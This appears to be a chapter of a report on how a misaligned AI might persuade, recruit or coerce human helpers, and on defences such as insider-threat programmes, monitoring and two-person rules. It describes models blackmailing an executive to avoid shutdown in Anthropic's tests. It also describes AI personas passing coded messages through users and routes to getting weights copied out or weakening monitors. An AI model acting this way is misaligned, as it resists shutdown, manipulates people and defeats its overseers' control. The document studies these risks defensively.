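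### The secret experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who did not know they were in a study. They ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a "delta" to any reply that changes their view. According to the team's abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), AI models drafted 16 replies to each post, another model picked the best, and an account posted it after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

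About 17% of these replies earned a delta, compared with 3% of human replies. The rate was 18% when the AI first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, and 9% for a model trained on the forum's successful comments.

These rates should be read with some caution. The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded the 583 that were later deleted, and the AI may have done better or worse on those. Users give up nothing by awarding a delta, and the human rate includes hasty replies. But the two more successful versions of the AI did better than about 96% of the forum's experienced and successful debaters, so weak competition is unlikely to be the only reason for the AI's advantage.

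Nobody on the forum had consented to the experiment. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The team said a researcher had checked every comment for harm. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the team argued the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules.

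The university stood by its approval of the study but gave the lead researcher a warning, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands, and the team decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

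The researchers were right that paid volunteers may behave differently from people in an ordinary online argument. But that doesn't justify the invented histories, since an AI can argue about teachers' pay without claiming to have survived an assault. Because of the dispute, no journal has published the full study, and the best field evidence on AI persuasion is a short abstract.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

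People can become attached to a chatbot over months of use. Many grew fond of GPT-4o, which had a warm and often flattering manner. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI (2026) later explained in its retirement notice that some users had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's style. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT in February 2026.

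*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from only 381 accounts over nine days of the first protest. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and 13% described relying on it for work. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts from the following months and found that people also objected to how OpenAI had made and handled the decision.

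By the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, only 0.1% of users chose it on a given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, a 2025 figure, that would still be 190,000 people. Some of them persisted, and in October 2026 a supporter proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026).

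The campaign is good evidence that attachment can motivate months of unpaid effort, and that a small group can get a company to reverse a decision, at least for half a year. It is not evidence that GPT-4o recruited anyone, because Lai and Wu studied public posts and could not tell whether the model had encouraged users to campaign. Many users also had practical reasons to complain.

However, a model could win defenders without planning to. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. If OpenAI released its weights, the model could run where OpenAI could neither monitor it nor switch it off. A misaligned AI might seek that outcome, so sincere supporters could help it without being asked.

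### Personas that set their users to work

*The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes something closer to recruitment. Lopez looked by hand through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts and found a pattern that took off in April 2025, mostly among users of GPT-4o. A user came to believe that a distinct persona had awakened in the chatbot. The user then began to post manifestos for it, set up forums and websites, and campaign for AI rights.

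Users also spread "seeds", prompts meant to call up similar personas in other people's chats, and "spores", files that let a persona continue on another company's model. In one case, two personas exchanged coded messages through their users, who probably did not know what the messages meant.

Lopez's cases are weak evidence of AI recruitment. Lopez found few transcripts of the private chats, so it is often unclear whether the user or the chatbot first suggested a project. Some users had started with a seed that someone else had written. Lopez collected cases that fitted a pattern and did not estimate how common they are. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post by another writer, calls the discussion so far fairly descriptive and asks what the comparison with parasites would predict.

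A commenter on Lopez's post objected that these users may have believed they were helping a conscious being in distress, which would make them misguided altruists rather than hosts to a parasite. Lopez replied that good motives don't make a relationship harmless, and that the chatbots had also inflated the users' sense of their own importance. The disagreement affects the remedy, because accurate information about chatbots might be enough for someone with a mistaken belief, but not for someone who has come to depend on feeling special.

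Lopez saw the activity decline starting in August 2025 and attributes this to the first removal of GPT-4o. If that is right, a company can disrupt many of these relationships at once by withdrawing a model, though in this case the withdrawal also set off a protest.

### What the model provider can see

A company that runs a chatbot can see both sides of a conversation, so it could search for messages where the model asks a user to preserve it, move it to another service, or post or contact someone on its behalf. These requests are a better sign of a campaign than affection from the user, which is common and usually harmless. The company can also link accounts that share a payment card, a device or an unusual pattern of requests.

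Threat reports by AI companies mostly concern people who use AI to deceive others, but some of the methods they describe would also suit an AI recruiting helpers. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, which OpenAI published in October 2026, describes a Russian campaign that OpenAI called Dark Clark, whose accounts the company banned. The operators ran a supposed research centre through an invented woman named Mia Clark. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's staff in Latin America apparently did their research in good faith, unaware that they were working for Russians. An AI could recruit unwitting helpers in the same way.

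Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI mostly saw the operators writing internal reports for a superior and seldom saw them producing propaganda. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes other operators who revealed themselves in a similar way, by asking for code to automate logins on several social networks and for help with work reports that disclosed their security precautions. An AI acting for itself would have no superior to report to, so this kind of evidence might be missing, although the AI's own notes could provide similar evidence.

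An AI can also manage such a campaign. In April 2025 Anthropic reported that an influence-for-hire business had used Anthropic's model Claude to run more than 100 invented personas on social media. Claude wrote for them and decided when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. People set the goals, but Claude did most of the daily management.

A provider sees only what happens on its own service, but OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that malicious activity is seldom limited to one platform. Even shared material may not prove that two operations are connected. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes accounts linked to two operations that posted the same images, which the company did not consider enough to connect the operations conclusively. If an AI runs on stolen weights or a model that anyone can download, there may be no provider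 monitoring it.

### What the social platform can see

Social platforms can see what accounts do in public, though usually not how a chatbot won someone over. Like hiring sites, they can check an account's age and devices. They can also see when it posts and which other accounts it repeats or praises. In early 2025, Meta removed a network of 658 Facebook accounts that targeted Romania. Between April and June of that year, Google removed nearly 11,000 YouTube channels and other accounts tied to state-linked campaigns. Platforms can therefore find large networks, but these totals don't show what share they miss.

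In the Zurich experiment, Reddit may have detected AI accounts that its users missed. The research team wrote that no user had ever suggested that AI was behind the comments. But Reddit said it had identified most of the accounts before the researchers revealed the experiment, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Reddit had an interest in appearing vigilant, however, and the accounts had still posted on more than a thousand threads.

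Account signals work best against fake supporters run by the same controller, like the second persona that Mythos 5 invented to vouch for its code. They work poorly against real supporters like the people Lopez describes, who posted from their own accounts, some of which were years old. A platform could notice that a user's earlier interests had been replaced by a stream of AI-written posts, but the user may have made that change freely.

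Timing can mislead too. The #keep4o posts appeared in a burst, as they would in a coordinated campaign, but OpenAI's announcement had given thousands of people the same reason to post on the same day.

Platforms and AI companies often judge an influence campaign by the size of its audience. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), for example, describes a supposed expert institute with a fairly small following. A small audience is less reassuring when a campaign aims to recruit helpers, because one committed reader may be enough.

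### Text detectors and watermarks

Text detectors are programs trained to tell AI writing from human writing. Early ones were unreliable. OpenAI's 2023 detector recognised only 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, and the company withdrew it within months. The best detectors are now much more accurate. In a 2025 study by Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, the commercial detector Pangram made almost no errors on medium and long passages. Short messages are harder to classify, and an AI that can test its drafts against a detector can keep rewriting until one passes.

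A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that a model adds as it writes. In a simple version, the model uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary in half before choosing each word, and slightly favours one half, called green. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the key can count the green words. In unmarked text of *n* words, about *n*/2 will be green by chance, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2.

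Suppose 140 of 200 words are green. That is 40 more than expected, or almost six standard deviations, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. In a 25-word chat message, a similar proportion would be 18 green words. About 2% of unmarked messages would score that high, which is far too many false alarms for a platform that handles millions of messages.

Google has put a more refined watermark, SynthID, into its Gemini models, and tested it on about 20 million responses without users noticing a loss of quality. But someone can weaken or remove a text watermark by having another model rephrase the text. The watermark also works only if whoever runs the model applies it. People who download an open model can leave it out, and so could an AI running on its own copy.

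Neither tool helps much in the private conversations where attachment forms. Someone who talks to a chatbot every evening already knows that an AI is writing. If an AI poses as a person in an encrypted chat, the platform can't read the messages to test them. As with job postings, even a perfect detector of AI-written text can't distinguish harmful text from honest text.

### What the person approached can do

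People are poor judges of whether a persuader is telling the truth. In the experiments with expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.05 between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and listeners' sense that it had lied. They also cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. Training people to spot falsehoods, or telling them they are talking to an AI, would therefore probably not protect them much.

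It may be more useful to teach people which requests should make them stop, whoever is asking and however good the reasons sound. Examples are requests to run an unfamiliar program, lend an account, pass on messages they can't read, or keep the conversation secret. An employer or chatbot company could advise people to wait a day and describe the request to someone outside the conversation. These experiments did not test such advice, so how well it works is unknown.

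Asking another chatbot for a second opinion is less safe than asking an outsider, who can check a claim against something the chatbot doesn't control. Lopez found that personas often carried over to other companies' models, sometimes at the chatbot's suggestion. The second chatbot may also agree with a user who pastes in the persona's account of events. Lopez reports that users most often broke free of a persona's influence when it told too blatant a lie.

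### Could a powerful AI persuade almost anyone?

Future systems might be far more persuasive. The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that people are wrong to picture a salesman. It describes a hypothetical politician whose AI has given excellent advice for a long time and then reports that a trusted adviser is disloyal. Staff memos and a think-tank report seem to agree, but AI shaped those too. When the politician asks for the case against the claim, the AI gives a weak one.

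On this view, an AI persuades through its record and its control over what people see, more than through clever arguments. The post answers three objections:

- AI may spread slowly in government. The post replies that officials already use it widely.
- People resist claims they would rather not believe. The post replies that a useful adviser gives them strong reasons to trust it, and that those who don't will fall behind rivals who do.
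- Other people, or other AIs, will expose the lie. The post replies that false beliefs often survive correction, and that other AIs may collude or be in no position to notice.

According to the post, an AI could probably convince most people of something slightly crazy, but not that 1 + 1 = 3.

The persuasion experiments give reasons to expect limits on how much an AI can persuade people. In the Science study, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add only about 1.6 points to its effect, and that combining the best techniques they tested would give an effect of about 16 points. There may also be a psychological limit to how far people can be persuaded, and few may want a long, dense political conversation with an AI outside a paid study. An AI must also reach people first, and platforms can make that difficult.

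But those experiments measured the effect of one or two conversations with a stranger. They provide little evidence about how persuasive an adviser would be after someone had relied on it for a year, or about whether the effect would fade if an AI talked to someone every day. The argument for extreme persuasion, however, assumes that the AI already has people's trust and shapes much of what they read, and an AI that has escaped and is writing to strangers would start without that trust or influence.

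Recruitment also depends more on the most willing people than on the average person. If an AI talked to 10 million people and one in 100,000 agreed to do something serious for it, it would have 100 helpers, even if public opinion had hardly moved. But someone could find or report any of those 10 million conversations.

The post suggests some precautions for the trusted adviser. If copies of an AI serve different officials, a government could avoid giving them a large shared memory, so that they cannot easily coordinate a story. It could also have competing AIs check one another, though this would fail if they colluded.

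### Protecting sincere advocacy

Some people sincerely believe that a company should preserve a model, or that AI systems deserve rights. Even Lopez, who worries about the personas, considers open campaigning for AI rights legitimate. A detection system that treats such views as signs of manipulation would silence these people and might drive them to private groups where nobody would notice a harmful request.

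Fake campaigns give companies an excuse to dismiss real critics. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two groups of accounts, likely from China, that had used its models to join the American debate about AI. Many Americans sincerely hold similar opinions, so an account's opinions can't show whether it is fake.

AI companies also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI decides when to retire a model, stores the conversations of people who object, and could claim that the model manipulated those people. Wu records that a member of OpenAI's technical staff said publicly that they hoped GPT-4o would die soon. If a company restricts accounts because it suspects AI manipulation, it should tell the users why, let them appeal, and let an outside body examine the decisions.

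Platforms can reduce the danger by acting on conduct instead of opinions. False identities, hidden control of many accounts and mass posting are grounds for removal, whatever cause they promote. A platform could ask whether it would remove the same posts if they demanded the return of a cancelled television series. Under that rule, it would remove a network of invented supporters but keep the account of someone who openly posts a chatbot's manifesto.

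The rule would also not apply to a real person whom an AI has persuaded, as long as that person only speaks. If the AI then asks for a password or access to a building, whoever controls that access can refuse without having to judge what the person believes.

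## Insider-threat programmes at AI laboratories

An AI company's staff control the access that an AI seeking human helpers would probably find most useful. They decide where a model runs, what it learns and who monitors it. Most of them also talk with the company's models all day, so a misaligned model could try to recruit them without contacting anyone outside the company.

### What one insider could provide

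RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights calls them the crown jewels of an AI organisation, because whoever holds them can use the model almost without restraint. If an AI got its own weights copied to outside machines, its developer could not switch that copy off. A single engineer at the laboratory might be able to make the copy, which thousands of hired couriers could not do because they cannot log in to the computers that hold the weights.

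An insider who works on a training run, the long computation that produces or changes a model, could alter it so that the next model inherits a goal the company never chose. Someone who maintains the monitoring system could exempt a group of agents from it. A senior manager could press for an early release. This favour would be the hardest to recognise, because managers routinely press for releases, usually for honest reasons.

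### A recruiter that staff talk to every day

Staff at an AI laboratory start conversations with its models many times a day as part of their job, so a model recruiting one of them would not have to find a target, invent a reason to meet or hide the relationship, as a foreign intelligence officer does. An employee may have complained to the model about a frustrating project while fixing a bug. If the model has access to company mail, it may also have read about a divorce or a refused promotion. Security staff would see no foreign trips, strange phone numbers or unexplained payments.

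The nearest real case is from 2022 and fairly mild. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was testing the chatbot LaMDA for biased language, came to believe that it was sentient. He said it had asked him for a lawyer, and he invited one to his home to talk with it. He also published some of his conversations with it, and Google dismissed him for breaking its confidentiality rules. Lemoine acted openly, and LaMDA may only have echoed his own questions. His case shows that an employee can come to act on a model's behalf, but not how often that would happen or whether a model could cause it deliberately.

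Laboratory staff know better than most people how models fail, which may protect them, but the persuasion experiments described earlier did not test laboratory staff. If the company keeps good records, it also has both sides of the recruiter's conversations, an advantage counter-intelligence services rarely have.

### Critical roles and vetting

An insider-threat programme begins with a list of the people who could do the most damage. Starting from actions instead of job titles works best. The company writes down the actions it could not easily undo, such as copying weights, changing a training run, switching off monitoring or releasing a model, and finds everyone who can take each one. The list often includes people whom nobody thinks of as powerful, such as the administrators of the approval software.

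At an AI laboratory, the list must also include agents and record which employee's permissions each agent acts with. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) makes this argument about governments, saying that the risk from misaligned models inside an agency can be functionally indistinguishable from that posed by human staff, and that existing insider programmes have yet to adapt.

The company then vets the people on the list. It confirms their identity and work history, asks about conflicts of interest and, for the most sensitive roles, may review their finances where the law allows. These checks are designed to find debts, lies and foreign ties. They would not reveal that someone might come to sympathise with a model, and a company would be wrong to screen for such sympathy, which some careful safety researchers share.

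Circumstances also change after hiring. Aldrich Ames had worked for the CIA for more than 20 years before he began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985. In a 2002 Defense Department study of 150 American spies, Katherine Herbig and Martin Wiskoff found that about two-thirds had volunteered. A programme that looks only for signs of an outside approach would miss volunteers like these, as well as an employee who offers to help a model without being asked.

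Contractors can be a larger gap in insider-threat programmes than employees. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people who had worked on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms. Anthropic wrote that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of these vendors. A few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including one of Anthropic's most capable, but they did not get any model weights. The access path stayed open for several weeks. After learning of it from an outside tip, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes and closed the path the same day.

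### Access limits and two-person rules

Limiting access reduces the number of people worth recruiting. A two-person rule also prevents anyone from taking a dangerous action alone. One authorised person requests the action, and another who understands it must approve it. Armed forces use such rules for nuclear weapons. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it required two people to authorise access to model weights, as one of more than 100 security controls.

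Suppose 50 people can each copy the weights alone, and an AI has an independent 2% chance of winning over each of them. The AI then has about a 64% chance of recruiting at least one. If the company cuts the list to 10 people, the chance falls to 18%. If copying the weights also requires two of those 10 people, it falls to 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that the 10 people are independent, and an in-house recruiter undermines that assumption. They may all use the same model every day, so an argument that persuades one may persuade another. The company can reduce the problem by choosing the approver at random from a different team. The approver should also read the original request, not an AI's summary of it. If an agent can approve with an employee's login, the rule no longer requires two people, so approval should require a physical act, such as touching a security key.

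People also stop paying attention when nearly every request is harmless. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report describes this happening with a less strict check than the two-person rule. The company's coding agent usually asks an employee for approval before it runs an unfamiliar command, but the requests are so rarely malicious that employees have become less cautious, and the company considers the review weak. A laboratory should therefore reserve the two-person rule for a few actions that are rare enough for people to think about each one.

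The US National Security Agency introduced a two-person rule for its system administrators in 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden took a vast number of secret documents. Its director also said it would automate much of the administrators' work and cut their number by about 90%. An AI laboratory that replaced administrators with automation would leave an AI fewer people to recruit, but might give the AI the access those people had.

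### Logs and warning signs

An insider-threat programme records who did what, so that investigators can reconstruct events and software can detect suspicious activity. At AI laboratories, AI now does much of this monitoring. In February 2026 Anthropic had a Claude model check at least 10% of the code edits and commands that agents produced for more than 90% of its employees. The model flagged about 10,000 cases a week. Other Claude models filtered and summarised these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full records. Pistillo and colleagues report later figures of about 100,000 flags and 50 records read. If the two sets of figures are comparable, the number of flags grew much faster than the number of records people read.

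In Anthropic's tests, the monitor caught 91% of 187 artificial examples of subtle attacks and all five real records that staff had edited to contain an attack. These results are encouraging for spotting harmful code and commands, but they are weak evidence that the monitor would detect an agent slowly befriending an engineer, since that might involve only pleasant conversation.

Anthropic has since widened its monitoring, which now covers most internal use of its frontier agents, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Its safety roadmap says that by January 2027 Anthropic aims to keep central records of all its critical development work and have AI search them for concerning behaviour by insiders, "both human and AI".

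An AI that searches those records would be judging other AI systems and the people who supervise it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, warns that AI systems may become able to manipulate the evidence about their own safety. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic asked a Claude model to review the August risk report, the model pointed out its own conflict of interest and made three criticisms that Anthropic accepted as fair. That candour is welcome but doesn't prove that a misaligned model would be candid. A laboratory can protect itself better by storing logs where no AI agent can change them, having another developer's model read some of them, and giving people a random sample that no AI has filtered.

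Traditional warning signs include sudden wealth, resentment, and requests for access that a job does not require. The signs are different when the recruiter is the company's own AI model. An employee might repeatedly ask to exempt the model from a check, run agents on work that nobody assigned, or, after an incident, defend the model with explanations that came only from it. These signs are not proof, because deadlines and enthusiasm produce the same behaviour. The company can start more fairly by searching the model's messages to employees for requests for favours or secrecy.

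### Investigations and departures

When a warning sign looks serious, a small team that does not report to the employee's manager should preserve the records and look for innocent explanations before speaking to the employee. The team can meanwhile suspend the employee's access to model weights without treating them as guilty, provided the company has made clear that such suspensions are routine.

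If the suspected recruiter is the company's own model, investigators have to keep their messages and notes on systems the model cannot read. They also have to consider that the employee may be innocent and the evidence false. A misaligned AI with access to internal systems would have a motive to discredit an employee who was obstructing it. Investigators should therefore be slow to act on any record an AI agent could have written, and look for corroboration from a door camera, a paper file or another person.

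Departures deserve special care. In insider cases collected by Carnegie Mellon University's CERT programme, most employees who stole intellectual property took some of it within about a month of resigning. A company normally closes a leaver's accounts, recovers their devices and reviews what they did in their last weeks. An AI laboratory must also shut down any agents and scheduled jobs still running under the person's name, because an AI could otherwise keep using the permissions of someone who has left and is not watching.

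### RAND's security levels

Many laboratory security plans borrow from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to a summary of the same name by Irregular, a co-author's company, Nevo and colleagues identified 38 ways to attack the weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one. They also described five security levels (SL), each designed to withstand a stronger opponent.

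| Level | Opponent it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | amateurs |
| SL2 | professionals looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | most operations by leading state agencies |
| SL5 | the top-priority operations of the most capable states |

RAND advised companies to reduce the number of people with access to weights, set up insider-threat programmes and hire outside teams to test their defences. Others have since built on RAND's security levels. In 2025 METR published an example safety framework for an imaginary developer, which sets SL3 as the minimum and includes measures against insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) gives a first version of detailed requirements for the highest level.

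RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to the know-how behind a model and identifies 44 ways to attack it. This know-how is harder to guard than weights because staff carry it in their heads and can pass it on in a short conversation. An AI inside the laboratory may already have it. An escaped or foreign AI that wanted to build a better successor might need to get it from an employee in conversation, which limits on data transfers would not prevent.

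RAND's security levels rank opponents mainly by money and skill, which fits a recruiting AI poorly. An in-house model might have no money but start with years of colleagues' trust and a good knowledge of the defences. It might also ask a helper only to approve something or change a setting, rather than to steal. A laboratory could meet SL3 for its weights and still have one engineer who can quietly reduce a model's monitoring.

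### What the laboratories promise

Anthropic, which publishes the most detail, said in February 2026 that the security standard for its most powerful models covers criminals and unsophisticated insiders but not "sophisticated insiders". The company defines these as people who have lasting access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. An AI that wanted the weights would try to recruit these people. The two-person rule still applies to them, but Anthropic does not claim that its defences as a whole would stop them.

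A separate Anthropic report, on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, covers only harm caused largely by the model and excludes cases that involve deliberate harm by people. A model recruiting an engineer would involve both, so assessments of either kind of harm could leave it out. The August report does not clearly address this problem. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, lists the eight paths to disaster that the August report examines, such as a model copying itself out of the company. A recruited employee could help with several of these paths, but recruitment is not one of them.

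Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* recommends a higher standard for when AI can do the work of a whole research team. Even malicious employees with the greatest possible access should then gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The controls would cover everyone, including the chief executive. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry and does not promise to meet it alone. In its roadmap, the company considers such AI plausible as soon as early 2027, so there may be little time to build these controls.

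OpenAI has tightened access too. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that the company had restricted sensitive projects to small groups of staff, required fingerprints to enter some rooms and blocked internet connections by default. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had reached outside systems during a test, OpenAI announced tighter limits on permissions and network access across its research systems, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The 2026 changes target the model, but narrower permissions also limit what a recruited employee can do for it.

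Outsiders can verify little of this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades AI companies, finds that their safety frameworks have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack genuinely independent audits or clear rules on who makes decisions.

### The White House deadlines

In September 2026 six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, and in December they agreed dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates. By 31 December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place, and they will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.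 There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

These commitments hardly address insider risk. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the controls concern what models can do, whether they are aligned, and whether they break into other systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that also refers to monitoring "the alignment of models". Neither account mentions vetting staff or limiting their access. By contrast, the voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in 2023 included investment in safeguards against insider threats, according to Akin Gump's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments* (2023).

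The new teams could help indirectly. An auditor who asks whether the monitoring works could also ask who can switch it off, and a board committee gives staff someone to tell if the problem is a senior executive. But each new team gives more people sensitive access. Laboratories should put the internal monitors and the outside auditors on the list of critical roles from their first day.

### Blackmail as a way to recruit

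An AI might also coerce an insider. In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers in a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model managed the company's email and learned from it that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Many models threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%.

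The scenario was highly artificial. The researchers placed the secret and the threat side by side and deliberately left the model few other ways to reach its goal. TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* notes that a similar blackmail test in the Claude 4 system card of May 2025 also used a pre-written fictional scenario. The survey paper *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints Anthropic's statement that it knew of no such case in real use. But the artificiality does not fully explain the blackmail, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that it thought the situation was real, against 7% where it wrote that it thought it was being tested.

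Anthropic has reported that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, no longer blackmail anyone in this test, but the test is famous and newer models may recognise it. In *Adapting Insider Risk Mitigations for Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Francesca Gomez reran the scenario with 10 models and let them take their objection to an outside reviewer, with a guaranteed pause in the meantime. Blackmail fell from about 39% of runs to about 1%. The pause partly met their objection, so the result doesn't show how the models would react to a final refusal.

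These experiments show that models can work out how to use a secret against someone, but not whether the threat would succeed, because no real executive had to decide whether to give in. They still suggest two inexpensive precautions. A laboratory can deny agents access to personnel files and private mail that they do not need for their work. It can also promise employees that they will not lose their jobs over an embarrassing secret if they report a threat to expose it, which takes away much of the blackmailer's power.

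### Evidence from prosecutions, intelligence and nuclear sites

No one has measured how well these programmes would stop an AI, so the evidence comes from cases of human theft and spying. The most relevant prosecution is that of Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a San Francisco jury convicted of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Starting in 2022, he copied more than a thousand files about the company's AI computing systems to a personal account while working with Chinese start-ups. Google found most of this only in the last days of 2023, when it searched his past activity after he had resigned and it had learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as a chief executive. The activity logs helped convict him, but they had not alerted Google in time.

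The case of Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, is closer to recruitment. In 2022 a jury convicted him of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. A Saudi official had given him an expensive watch and about $300,000, and he had looked up private information about the kingdom's critics. He managed Twitter's relations with prominent users in the Middle East, so contact with the official was part of his job. Conversations with an AI are also part of a laboratory employee's job, and would look just as normal.

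Intelligence agencies vet and watch their staff far more closely than any AI company does, and they have still missed spies for years. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames passed two lie-detector tests while working for Moscow. The FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied, with interruptions, from 1979 to 2001. While looking for him, the FBI suspected an innocent CIA officer, Brian Kelley, who spent well over a year on forced leave. Investigators identified Hanssen only after they bought a file from a former Russian intelligence officer.

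Searching for spies, like screening job postings, produces many false positives because spies are rare. In 2003 America's National Research Council considered a hypothetical lie-detector test of 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies. A test sensitive enough to catch eight of the spies would also fail about 1,600 innocent people, and reducing that number to about 40 would let eight spies pass. Software that looks for unusual behaviour has the same trade-off. Much of the published research uses artificial data, and one popular set from Carnegie Mellon contains 70 malicious insiders among 1,000 employees, far more than a real company would have. High accuracy on such data is a poor guide to how many honest people a laboratory would investigate.

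Colleagues who notice warning signs may not report them. Supervisors of Jack Teixeira, an American airman who posted secret documents online, had warned him more than once about looking at intelligence his job did not require, but they did not properly report his behaviour. The Air Force later disciplined 15 people.

Nuclear sites rely more on physical barriers and two-person rules than AI laboratories do. In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan note that insiders committed or assisted nearly all the thefts of weapons-usable nuclear material whose circumstances are known. They warn managers against assuming that vetting has solved the problem or that their own organisation is different. In August 2014, someone inside Belgium's Doel nuclear power station drained the oil from a turbine, which ruined it and shut down the reactor for months. The authorities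 have never publicly identified the culprit, although only people with authorised access could have reached the valve.

This record overstates how often safeguards fail, because a plot that a two-person rule discouraged never becomes a case. Still, tips, departures and luck exposed many insiders whom routine monitoring had missed. A laboratory should expect more from limiting what one person can do than from spotting someone who has changed sides.

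### Trust and dissent

Surveillance can also damage the loyalty it is meant to protect. A 2022 analysis by Ravid and colleagues, which combined 94 samples of workers, found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance, but it did somewhat increase stress. In an experiment by Chase Thiel and colleagues, people who knew they were being monitored were more likely to cheat, apparently because they felt less responsible for their own conduct. The effect weakened when people thought they were treated fairly. These studies mostly concern ordinary jobs, but a resentful researcher is easier to recruit, whether by a person or by an AI that is always available to listen.

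An insider-threat programme can also be used against critics. OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 and accused him of leaking information. He said the document in question was harmless and that he had angered managers by telling the board that the company's security was too weak. OpenAI denied that his complaint led to the dismissal. Outsiders can't settle who was right, so a company that investigates its own critics will look guilty even when it is honest. If staff conclude that raising a concern makes them suspects, the laboratory loses the people most likely to notice that a model is behaving strangely.

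Secrecy also creates safety risks. When a company confines a project to a few people, fewer colleagues can spot mistakes in it. A small, isolated team that works all day with one unreleased model also has fewer outsiders to consult if the model starts to persuade its members of something.

Some measures harm innocent employees much more than others. A rule that no one acting alone may copy a model's weights puts no individual under suspicion, because it applies to everyone from the newest engineer to the chief executive. If a laboratory searched employees' messages for signs of sympathy with a model, it would be punishing people for an opinion, and nearly everyone it flagged would be innocent. A laboratory can therefore set strict limits on a few dangerous actions, monitor its models closely and its staff lightly, and investigate individuals only when there is evidence of a specific act.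 Employees should know what the company records, and someone outside the management chain should approve each investigation and hear appeals.

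## Reporting channels for employees, hired workers and the people approached

A person who turns an AI down and tells nobody leaves it free to ask someone else. If the person reports the approach instead, investigators get a message, an account name or a wallet address, which they can use to look for others the AI has contacted or paid. They can then warn those people and freeze the money. A helper who has already done part of the work can tell them more, such as what the AI asked for and how it pays.

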